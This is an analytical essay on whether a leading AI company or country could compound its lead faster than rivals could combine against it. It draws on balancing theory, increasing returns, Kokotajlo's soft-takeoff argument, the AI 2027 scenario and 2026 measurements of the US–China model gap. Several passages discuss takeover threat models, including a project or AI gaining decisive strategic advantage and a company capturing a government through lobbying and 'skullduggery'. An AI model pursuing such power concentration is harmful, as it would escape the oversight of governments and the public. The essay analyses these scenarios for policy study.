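# Could an AI leader outgrow any coalition against it? Compounding advantages, diffusion and the time left to respond

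## What would it take for an AI leader to outgrow its rivals?

The leader in artificial intelligence (AI) is the company, country or bloc with the most capable AI at a given time, and the followers are its rivals. Some researchers argue that a lead in AI can compound, since better AI speeds up AI research, brings in money for more computing power and attracts more users. Others expect leads to stay small because know-how spreads and followers copy what works. A leader is usually weaker than all its rivals combined, so they can restrain it by joining forces. But if its strength grows faster than they can join forces, it may become stronger than all of them combined.

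Some arithmetic shows how much faster it would have to grow. Suppose the leader has 40 units of strength and its rivals have 60 between them ("strength" here stands for whatever mix of economic, technical and military power would settle a conflict). If the leader grows by 50% a year and the rivals by 10%, the leader passes their combined total after about 16 months. If the leader grows by 12% and they still grow by 10%, it needs more than 22 years. At equal percentage rates it never passes them, however fast everyone is growing. In general the time to overtake is

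$$T = \frac{\ln(R/L)}{g_L - g_R}$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the starting strengths of the leader and of its rivals combined, and $g_L$ and $g_R$ are their continuously compounded growth rates. Until $T$ runs out, rivals who combined could still match the leader. That period is the window for balancing.

In international relations, balancing means acting against a power that threatens to dominate. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to do this because no world government protects them, and he distinguished two ways of doing it. In internal balancing, a state builds up its own economic and military strength. In external balancing, it strengthens or enlarges an alliance, or weakens the opposing one. A follower in AI might balance internally by building its own data centres and training its own models, or externally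 by pooling computing power with other followers or joining them in withholding chips from the leader. External balancing can in principle work faster because the strength already exists, but allies must first agree on terms, and each would prefer to leave the effort and expense to the others.

### Increasing and diminishing returns

The leader can keep growing faster than everyone else only if its size helps it grow. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that having more of something makes it easier to gain more. The best-known account of how this can turn a small early lead into a lasting one is W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which grew out of a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

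Arthur imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and half prefer A while half prefer B. Each purchase makes the chosen technology a little better, because experience with using it leads to improvements. Buyers weigh their own taste against the number of people who have already chosen each technology. At first they follow their taste, and the difference in adoptions drifts up and down like a running count of coin tosses. Sooner or later, one technology gets so far ahead by chance that even buyers who prefer the other choose it. From then on every buyer chooses it, and its lead grows with each purchase.

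The point of no return is easy to write down. Buyers who prefer B switch to A once

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b - a}{s}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the earlier adopters of each technology, $b - a$ is how much more these buyers would value B if nobody had adopted either, and $s$ is the value that each further adopter adds. If they value B by 10 units more and each adopter adds 1 unit, A needs a lead of more than 10. If each adopter adds 5 units, a lead of 3 is enough. So the stronger the increasing returns, the smaller the lead that decides the contest. A lead below the threshold only shifts the odds: where lock-in comes at a lead of 10 in either direction, a technology that is 5 ahead goes on to win three times out of four.

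The winner need not be the better technology. Arthur's example was the car engine. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and their production runs widened its lead. Arthur cited later engineering work suggesting that steam might have been better if properly developed, though he urged caution about such claims.

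Diminishing returns work the other way, because each further gain is harder to get than the one before. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the good dam sites first. Arthur (1996) writes in *Increasing Returns and the Two Worlds of Business* that companies that get ahead in such a market eventually run into limitations, and market shares settle at a predictable level. In his model, switching from increasing to diminishing returns takes only a minus sign. When each adoption makes a technology less attractive, a large lead drives all buyers to the technology that is behind, and the two end up with equal shares whatever happened early on. If returns increase at first but the gains from experience later run out, the two technologies can still share the market. That case matters for AI, where a loop might be strong for some years and then weaken.

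Arthur's model shows that a small lead can decide a contest, but it is not a model of rivalry between powers. He assumed that both technologies were open to everyone and that nobody could price or manipulate them. An AI leader owns its models and can keep its methods secret, so its position is stronger than technology A's. But Arthur's buyers simply take the better option on the day they arrive, whereas a leader's rivals can see a threat coming, accept a loss now to avoid a larger one later, and act together. One result does carry over, at least roughly. Before lock-in, a small subsidy can change which technology wins by shifting the threshold, but after lock-in it has no effect because the gap is already large and keeps growing. If AI has increasing returns of this kind, followers who wait for proof that the leader is pulling away will have to make a much bigger effort than those who move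 early.

### When is an advantage decisive?

The most widely used term for the end point is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A company with 90% of the market for AI would not meet this definition, and neither would a country with the largest economy and the best army if the other countries could still defeat it together. Bostrom treated having such an advantage and choosing to use it as separate questions.

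It can be hard to tell whether anyone has met the bar, even in hindsight. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online group reading Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that this monopoly might have been enough to dominate the world if the United States had attacked Soviet cities and quickly built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. He thought its army would more likely have overrun the rest of Europe. The reply is reasonable, because a weapon that no rival has is not decisive if there are too few of them or if the other side can absorb the damage.

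*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes a related but less demanding condition. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which the differences between leader and follower widen over time and steadily limit the follower's ability to contest the leader's position. Unlike Bostrom's term, which refers to a level of power, RAND's refers to a trend, so a leader could have a decisive economic advantage while still being too weak to dominate anyone. Rivals could then still balance against the leader, but their opportunity to do so would be shrinking. RAND's model contains only two blocs and no alliances, so a follower's failure to keep up in the model does not show that a coalition would also fail.

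### A lead in months and a lead in capability

People usually state leads in AI as a time lag. A follower is six months behind if it can do today what the leader could do six months ago. The capability gap is how much more the leader's AI can do than the follower's at the same moment. The two are easy to confuse because they move together as long as progress is steady.

If capability doubles every $D$ months and the follower is $t$ months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of $2^{t/D}$. With a six-month lag, the leader is twice as capable as the follower if capability doubles every six months. If it doubles every month, the same lag spans six doublings, and the leader is 64 times as capable.

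| Time for capability to double | Gap at a six-month lag | Gap at a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 8 times |

A steady or even shrinking lag in months therefore does not by itself show that the gap in capability is harmless. If a follower goes from six months behind to three while the time capability takes to double drops from six months to one, the leader's advantage grows from 2 times to 8 times.

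The change can also happen quickly. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and has been doubling its capability every six months, and its AI then becomes good enough at research to cut the doubling time to one month. The follower is on the same path and will get the same boost six months later. By then, the leader will have gone from 2 times as capable as the follower to 64 times, passing about 11 times after three months. The lag stays at six months throughout, so anyone tracking only the lag would miss the change.

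Whether a coalition can match the leader depends on the gap between the leader and each follower. If capabilities simply added up, two equal followers could match a leader twice as capable as each of them, but it would take 64 to match a leader 64 times as capable. Real capabilities probably add up less well, since many copies of a weaker model may never solve a problem that a stronger model can.

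There are reasons not to read too much into the number 64, however. No agreed unit says what "twice as capable" means, and a large gap on some scale may make little practical difference on tasks that both models already do well. A leader also needs time to turn better AI into factories, weapons or income. If that takes two years and the lag is six months, followers will have AI of the same quality long before the leader has finished building. (How long the lag actually is, for followers in late 2026, is something that researchers can measure. The gap in practical power is much harder to observe.)

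### What pushes a lead apart and what closes it

There are three main proposals for how a lead in AI could grow. The first is automated research, in which the leader's AI helps build the next model, so a better model brings the following one sooner. The second is reinvested revenue, in which better AI earns more money to buy more of the computing power that trains and runs AI. The third is user data, which shows where a model fails and what people want from it. The leader uses this data to improve the model, which attracts more users, who provide more data.

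Diffusion, the spread of a technology or its know-how from the leader to others, works against a compounding lead and has often done so in the past. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 2026 essay that shares its title and author with the RAND report, cites Britain's early monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, which both gave way to diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. The essay also warns against assuming that diffusion closes every gap at the same time. A follower may copy the leader's methods and build models just as good, yet still have fewer data centres and far fewer businesses using its AI, so the gap in income and computing power can keep widening after the capability gap has closed.

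The answer may also depend on who the leader is, because a company starts with a very small share of the world's resources. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still account for only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive, and that at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce everyone, since it could aim at a narrower target, such as control of the armed forces, or steal what it could not make. Christiano thought governments were much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with taking theirs, unless a fast jump in capability caught the world unprepared.

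Leading AI companies are now far larger than a billion-dollar project, but they still start far behind the strongest countries. At the growth rates in the first example, 50% a year against 10%, a country with a quarter of the world's strength would overtake everyone else combined in about three and a half years. A company that started with a thousandth of its rivals' strength would need about 22 years, and its own government would be among those able to stop it. A bloc of countries starts stronger than any of its members, and each country that joins leaves one fewer for the opposing coalition. But the bloc has to hold together, and its members may disagree about who controls the AI.

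## Can a leader win without a sudden jump in capability?

The earliest arguments that one AI project could overpower everyone else relied on a sudden jump in capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and later Bostrom in *Superintelligence* described an intelligence explosion, in which an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself and each improved version is better at making further improvements. If this takes a few weeks, even a three-month lead is enough, because the leader would finish before its rival's explosion began and before anyone had time to form a coalition.

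The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, thought this unlikely. In his view, progress comes mostly from many small improvements that different people make in different places and then trade. Paul Christiano also expected growth to be continuous and spread over many projects, though very fast. His slogan for the future was "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". People who hold this view often conclude that no single project could become dominant, because others would always be only slightly weaker and could combine against it.

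Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's forecast but not that conclusion. ("Soft takeoff" means a gradual transition.) He estimated a 30% or greater chance that one project, or one AI, would still gain the ability to take over the world.

### A thirty-year lead in a faster world

The argument starts from Kokotajlo's claim that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. He expresses this advantage in Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. In one of his examples, a single iron-hulled steamship of 1860 could defeat all the ships in the best fleets of 1850 together.

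If a 30-year lead in technology was once enough for conquest, and progress becomes $k$ times as fast, then the lead needed is $30/k$ years. That is three years at 10 times the speed, and a little under four months at 100 times. No great power got 30 years ahead of the others during the Industrial Revolution, but technology companies are often a few months or a year ahead of their competitors.

The historical step is guesswork, and Kokotajlo admits that he is no historian. The comparison also sends a whole country back in time, with its factories, trained pilots and population. A company 30 years ahead in software alone would have none of these and would first have to buy, build or seize them. So the comparison works better for a country that already uses its AI across its economy and army than for a company with a very good model.

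### Hoarding

Kokotajlo argues, against a common objection, that a project could pull ahead of the world without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In his simple model, each project publishes its new ideas or keeps them secret, and it can use its own secret ideas plus all public ones. Suppose that 1,000 ideas are public, the leader has 100 secret ones, and ten followers have 50 secret ones each. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and each follower 1,050, so the leader is ahead of every follower, even though the followers know up to 1,500 ideas between them. If knowing more ideas also makes it easier to find new ones, the leader's margin over each follower grows.

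The same example shows how much the leader gains from its followers staying apart. If the followers shared their secrets and had no duplicates, they would have 1,500 ideas against the leader's 1,100. Kokotajlo replies that AI research is harder to pool than trade, because it depends on rare, talented people talking face to face, and that a successful coalition would just be another project, which could gain a decisive strategic advantage itself. The second reply may be true, but it implies that a coalition can stop the original leader. A more serious difficulty for the coalition is keeping its pooled ideas from the leader. Large groups tend to leak more than small ones, so the leader might learn most of the followers' 500 secrets while they learn few of its 100.

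Hoarding works only if the leader can keep its secrets and survive without the income from selling them. Kokotajlo expected innovation to speed up 10 to 100 times but leaks and spying to become only a bit more frequent, since spies and employees would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still didn't have an atomic bomb until four years after the United States. Britain lost its early monopoly in machinery despite laws to protect it, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy is much leakier than one AI project.

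He pointed out that the AI company DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year and that its parent company kept covering the losses. Critics replied that this could not last in an economy growing as fast as Christiano expected, because an investor rich enough to fund the leading project one year would be comparatively poor a few years later unless the project had been selling something. The problem now looks less serious, because AI companies sell access to their models while keeping the methods behind them secret.

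In Kokotajlo's example, a leader starts one year ahead and loses half of that lead to spying, leaks and sales. He equates the remaining six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which would require progress 30 to 300 times as fast. But he started by assuming progress 10 to 100 times as fast, which makes six months equal to only 5 to 50 years. Within that range, a six-month lead reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

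### Leads in ideas and leads in time

The argument also had a deeper flaw, which Kokotajlo found himself a few months after publishing it. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused two measures of a lead. One is the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks, which is a kind of capability gap. The other is the time lag, which is roughly

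$$\text{time lag} \approx \frac{H}{r}$$

where $H$ is the number of hoarded ideas and $r$ is the number of new ideas the follower gains each year.

Suppose the leader is 300 ideas ahead and the follower gains 100 a year, which puts the follower three years behind. If everyone's progress then becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and a 300-idea lead amounts to less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to hoard 3,000 ideas. In the 2019 argument, faster progress shrinks the lead a conqueror needs from 30 years to three, but the argument leaves out that it also shrinks the lead the leader has.

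Whether the hoard can grow fast enough depends on where the leader gets its ideas. If every project hoards everything, the lag does not shrink. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead finds only 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars and providing 90% of their acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically. Under these conditions, he concluded, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

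The improved argument keeps the historical premise and the conversion, and adds the question of whether a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could last for a few years. Leaks and the need to sell innovations would shorten the lead, and faster general progress would shorten it automatically. Hoarding, lobbying for rules that keep competitors out, and the leader's greater appeal to talented people and investors would lengthen it. Kokotajlo thought these advantages would have to be very strong to outweigh the factors that shorten the lead if the leader made only a small part of the world's progress. But he believed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

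One commenter asked whether the ability to conquer should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky". But the 2019 argument still fails if the lead is measured in ideas. In the example above, 30 years of progress at the old pace is 3,000 ideas, and a leader 300 ideas ahead is no closer to a 3,000-idea lead after everyone has sped up.

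By then the two sides had moved closer. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he did not expect a company to do it. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company taking over the US government, not going to war with it. The company would use lobbying and activism made more effective by its technology, plus "some skullduggery".

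### How long would secrets have to last?

Adding leaks to the model shows what the disagreement turns on. Let $s$ be the share of the leader's new ideas that it finds itself and keeps secret, and let $m$ be the average time before the followers get hold of such an idea. If the followers have no secrets of their own and progress is steady, the lag settles at

$$\text{time lag} = s \times m$$

A leader that finds 30% of its ideas in-house and keeps each one secret for a year will be about 0.3 years ahead, however fast everyone is progressing. The lead is proportional to how long the secrets last, so a leader would have to keep each one for about $100/k$ years to gain the $30/k$ years needed for conquest.

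| Speed of progress, compared with the industrial era | Lead needed | Secrets must last, if the leader finds 10% of its ideas in-house | If it finds 30% | If it finds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 30 years | 300 years | 100 years | 60 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 30 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 3 years | 1 year | 7 months |

If research runs 100 times as fast, keeping a secret for one year gives a leader as much of a head start as keeping it for 100 years at the old speed. Nobody could have kept industrial secrets that long, but keeping an AI secret for one year is possible. So a leader that does 30% of the research can reach the threshold if leaks continue at today's rate. It cannot if leaks speed up by the same factor as research, because a secret that would once have lasted ten years would then last about five weeks, and the leader would be no closer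 to the threshold than it was at the old speed.

There are good reasons to expect leaks to lag behind, because they depend on people changing jobs, talking to friends or taking bribes, and AI does not obviously make those things happen 100 times as often. When another commenter on the review made a similar point, Kokotajlo agreed that it would matter but did not know whether it would be enough to overcome the automatic shrinking of leads. Followers would also need time to learn to use whatever they had stolen.

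But followers can also discover ideas independently, without a leak. If their research speeds up as much as the leader's, the leader's secrets will last a correspondingly shorter time, even if none are stolen. So besides good security, the leader needs its research to speed up more than its followers' does. That could happen if its best AI does much of the research and it does not let anyone else use that AI.

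### A forecast of a widening lead

That is roughly what happens in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a later scenario about an invented American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In late 2025 its competitors are three to nine months behind. By early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI, and faster than its competitors are improving theirs. By September 2027 it is improving them about 50 times as fast as it would without AI. It keeps its best models in-house for months and sells weaker ones.

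In this story, the lead hardly grows when measured in months. In July 2027 the other American companies release models approaching the one OpenBrain had in January, which leaves them about six months behind. China goes from six months behind in mid-2026 to two in August 2027, because it has stolen one of OpenBrain's models and learned the design of the next. But AI makes China's research only 10 times as fast, compared with 25 times for America's. At the American pace, two months of work on algorithms is equal to about four years without AI. The leaks also stop in August, when the Americans catch the last Chinese spy.

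OpenBrain's rivals do not combine against it, although they have the means. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, while the other American companies have about 50% between them. Instead of pooling it, they ask the government for regulations to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has the president's support. Officials draw up a plan to take the other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. The rivals' attempt to restrain OpenBrain fails for political reasons, while they still have more than twice its computing power.

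The same logic applies to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander notes that in the scenario the best open-weight models are one or two years behind the leader and the intelligence explosion takes only a year or two, so it is largely over by the time they reach the leader's starting level.

Some readers disputed the scenario's starting point, that one company leads its competitors by at least three months. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* called this "very wrong" and predicted fiercer competition. The evidence from 2025 supports that objection. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader doubted that there was a leader at all, since different companies were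 ahead in different areas.

The forecast of a three-to-nine-month lead in late 2025 was therefore wrong. This is much weaker evidence about whether leads compound, because AI was still speeding up research only a little, and less than the scenario had assumed. Even with the assumed speedup, outsiders would have struggled to see the effect so early. The scenario attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms, so improving algorithms 50% faster speeds up overall progress by about 25%. After six months, that would put a company about six weeks further ahead of a rival with no AI help. OpenBrain's rivals had some AI help, so its lead over them would have grown by less.

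The close race does matter in another way, because it gives the leader a smaller initial lead to compound. By the 30-year yardstick, a two-month lead would be decisive only if progress were 180 times as fast as in the industrial era. But one company could still get a few months ahead, through luck or a good decision, just as research automation takes off.

The general pace has also been slower than in the scenario. Progress on measurable forecasts ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July 2026. But the scenario used the dates that Kokotajlo and colleagues considered most likely, and they later added a note that their median forecasts had been somewhat later.

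The race in the first half of 2026 is a slightly better test, because AI was by then helping more with research. Anthropic had an especially strong lead in coding tools, which AI developers use to speed up their own work, and its Claude Mythos model seemed to secure that lead. Yet Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI catching up within months, with many insiders switching back to its tools. This is only moderate evidence against a strong compounding effect at that stage, because it compares products on sale and a company may have better models in-house.

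The well-known 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* made a similar mistake when it predicted that open models would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts this as the essay's clearest miss.

The main reason for discounting the 2025 result was that AI was barely speeding up research, which is no longer true. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that by November AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario.

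## How far behind the leader are followers today?

If AI now speeds up research that much at one company, its followers might already be falling further behind. Measurements from 2026 do not settle whether they are. The best Chinese models were between one and eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. Some observers thought the gap was disappearing, while others expected it to grow. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured the gap.

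Researchers first need one scale for all models, because tests go out of date and few models have taken all of them. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model a capability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\delta$, and picks the values that best fit

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a version of a method that places models' capability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. In that method, a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its capability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if the question is one unit easier. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

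### Averages since 2023

Leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, so outsiders can use them only through the company. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is therefore a rough guide to how far China is behind the United States.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3 months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 90% interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model's score until OpenAI released o1-mini. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at 4 months, or 8 points.

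The rise from 3 months to 4 is weak evidence that followers were falling further behind, since it is within the first estimate's margin of error and Epoch had changed its method. Both figures also favor the followers, because Epoch counted an open model as caught up unless the closed model scored significantly higher. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the 2026 average rose to 6 months. The 8-point gap suggests a similar lag, because a frontier rising 14 points a year takes about 7 months to gain that much.

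Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of 7 months, using data from 2023 to December 2025 and treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest for GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

Tests of particular skills give similar figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts open models 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks in October 2026 and about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly in September. It also lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, so a hobbyist can run AI about as good as the leader's was a year earlier.

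*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues against drawing one trend through all these years, because each benchmark belongs to a particular period. It distinguishes three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the era of early chatbots, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the era of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, open models took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

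Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. The fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 roughly fits that rule, but the fall to 6 does not, and three eras are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI and Anthropic also sped up, releasing a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with 120 days in the era before. By the time the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

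### Government tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about 8 months behind the American frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of them not public, and fixed the list before seeing any results. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then 8 months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it looked about as good as American models that were 2 months old.

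The next result was better for the followers. CAISI (2026) finished testing GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), on 8 July. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to GPT-5.2, which is six months older, and on cyber tasks it performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The model matched closed models from 4 months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on long simulated attacks against computer networks it only matched one from almost 7 months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up on cyber skills at least until mid-2026. The institute treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, but they are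 closer to what a real attacker would have to do.

### Kimi K3 and the disagreement of 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which produces the part of a website or app that users see. Until then, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for model intelligence that month, and quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile".

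The gap then seemed to shrink further. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 15% early in the year and 9% in May. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, put the lag at two to three months.

Kimi K3 looked much weaker in other tests. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had it attack a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. It was also asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The assessment was preliminary and used few benchmarks, but these differences are too large to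 be noise.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, compared the same model on two broad indexes. On the one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

| Measured by | Date | Follower and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models, ECI, average since 2023 | 3 months |
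| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models, ECI, average since January | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
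| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

In late November, Ahmed (2026) gave the most pessimistic recent view of China's position, forecasting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). A nine-month gap would be longer than the recent measurements, but within the range Epoch has recorded since 2023.

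Together, the broad tests suggest the best Chinese models were about four to seven months behind the best released American ones in mid-2026. The shorter estimates mostly come from tests that favour coding and other skills followers have focused on.

### Choice of tests

Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so, as scaling01 argues, it measures everyday usefulness well but general ability poorly. Kimi K3 is very good at coding, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

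The choice of test can affect whether a follower appears to have caught up, even within one field. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, its August model. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a benchmark of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a benchmark of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

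Another problem with percentage gaps is that they shrink as tests become too easy. If the leader scores 60 and the follower 51, the follower is 15% behind. If they later score 97 and 94, the follower is 3% behind, although it makes twice as many mistakes as the leader. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but they scored 44% and 78% on translating programs from one programming language to another. Some of the fall from 15% to 3% in Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate could therefore come from tests becoming too easy.

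Developers can also train a model on practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than it improves its general ability. This could explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by 2 months on the tests its developer chose but by 8 months on CAISI's, though DeepSeek may simply have picked the tests its model did best on. Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

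In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want people to see them as close behind. But he calls it naive to attribute their results to that alone, and considers their models strong. In some cases, the American company has the better product despite a lower score. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

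### The time needed to reach today's frontier

A follower that is five months behind will not necessarily reach today's frontier in five months. The usual lag looks backward, to when the leader had the follower's present capability. A forward-looking lag runs from the day the leader reaches a level to the day the follower reaches it, so it depends on how fast the follower improves. The time that the follower still needs is

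$$\frac{C_L - C_F}{g_F}$$

where $C_L$ and $C_F$ are the index scores of the leader and the follower, and $g_F$ is the number of points the follower gains each year.

The best yardstick for this is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 but held back from general release. It has no official ECI score, but scaling01 estimates 161, compared with 155.5 for Kimi K3. Moonshot's models have been gaining 13.8 points a year, so Moonshot would need almost five more months to close the 5.5-point gap. Kimi K3 appeared 100 days after Mythos Preview, so the forward-looking lag is about eight months, while the backward-looking lag was about five. Using fitted trend lines, scaling01 estimates a lag of 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai, which would put both level with Mythos Preview in late December 2026. A single trend line for all Chinese models gives 11 months.

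A leader can break away without changing a follower's backward-looking lag. Kimi K3 scores between two American models from February and March, so its backward-looking lag would be the same if Mythos Preview were twice as far ahead, or did not exist. A sudden jump by the leader shows up first in the forward-looking lag, which nobody can measure until the follower reaches the same level.

Mythos Preview seems to have been such a jump, at least in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts it about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of cyber benchmarks. If followers had kept their old pace, the jump would have added about seven months to the time they needed to match it. UK AISI warned in its July evaluation that the lag it measured could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

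A follower seems to have quickly matched a leading model on one important skill. In September, an American AI developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint report with the House's select committee on China, cites this finding and concludes that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity.

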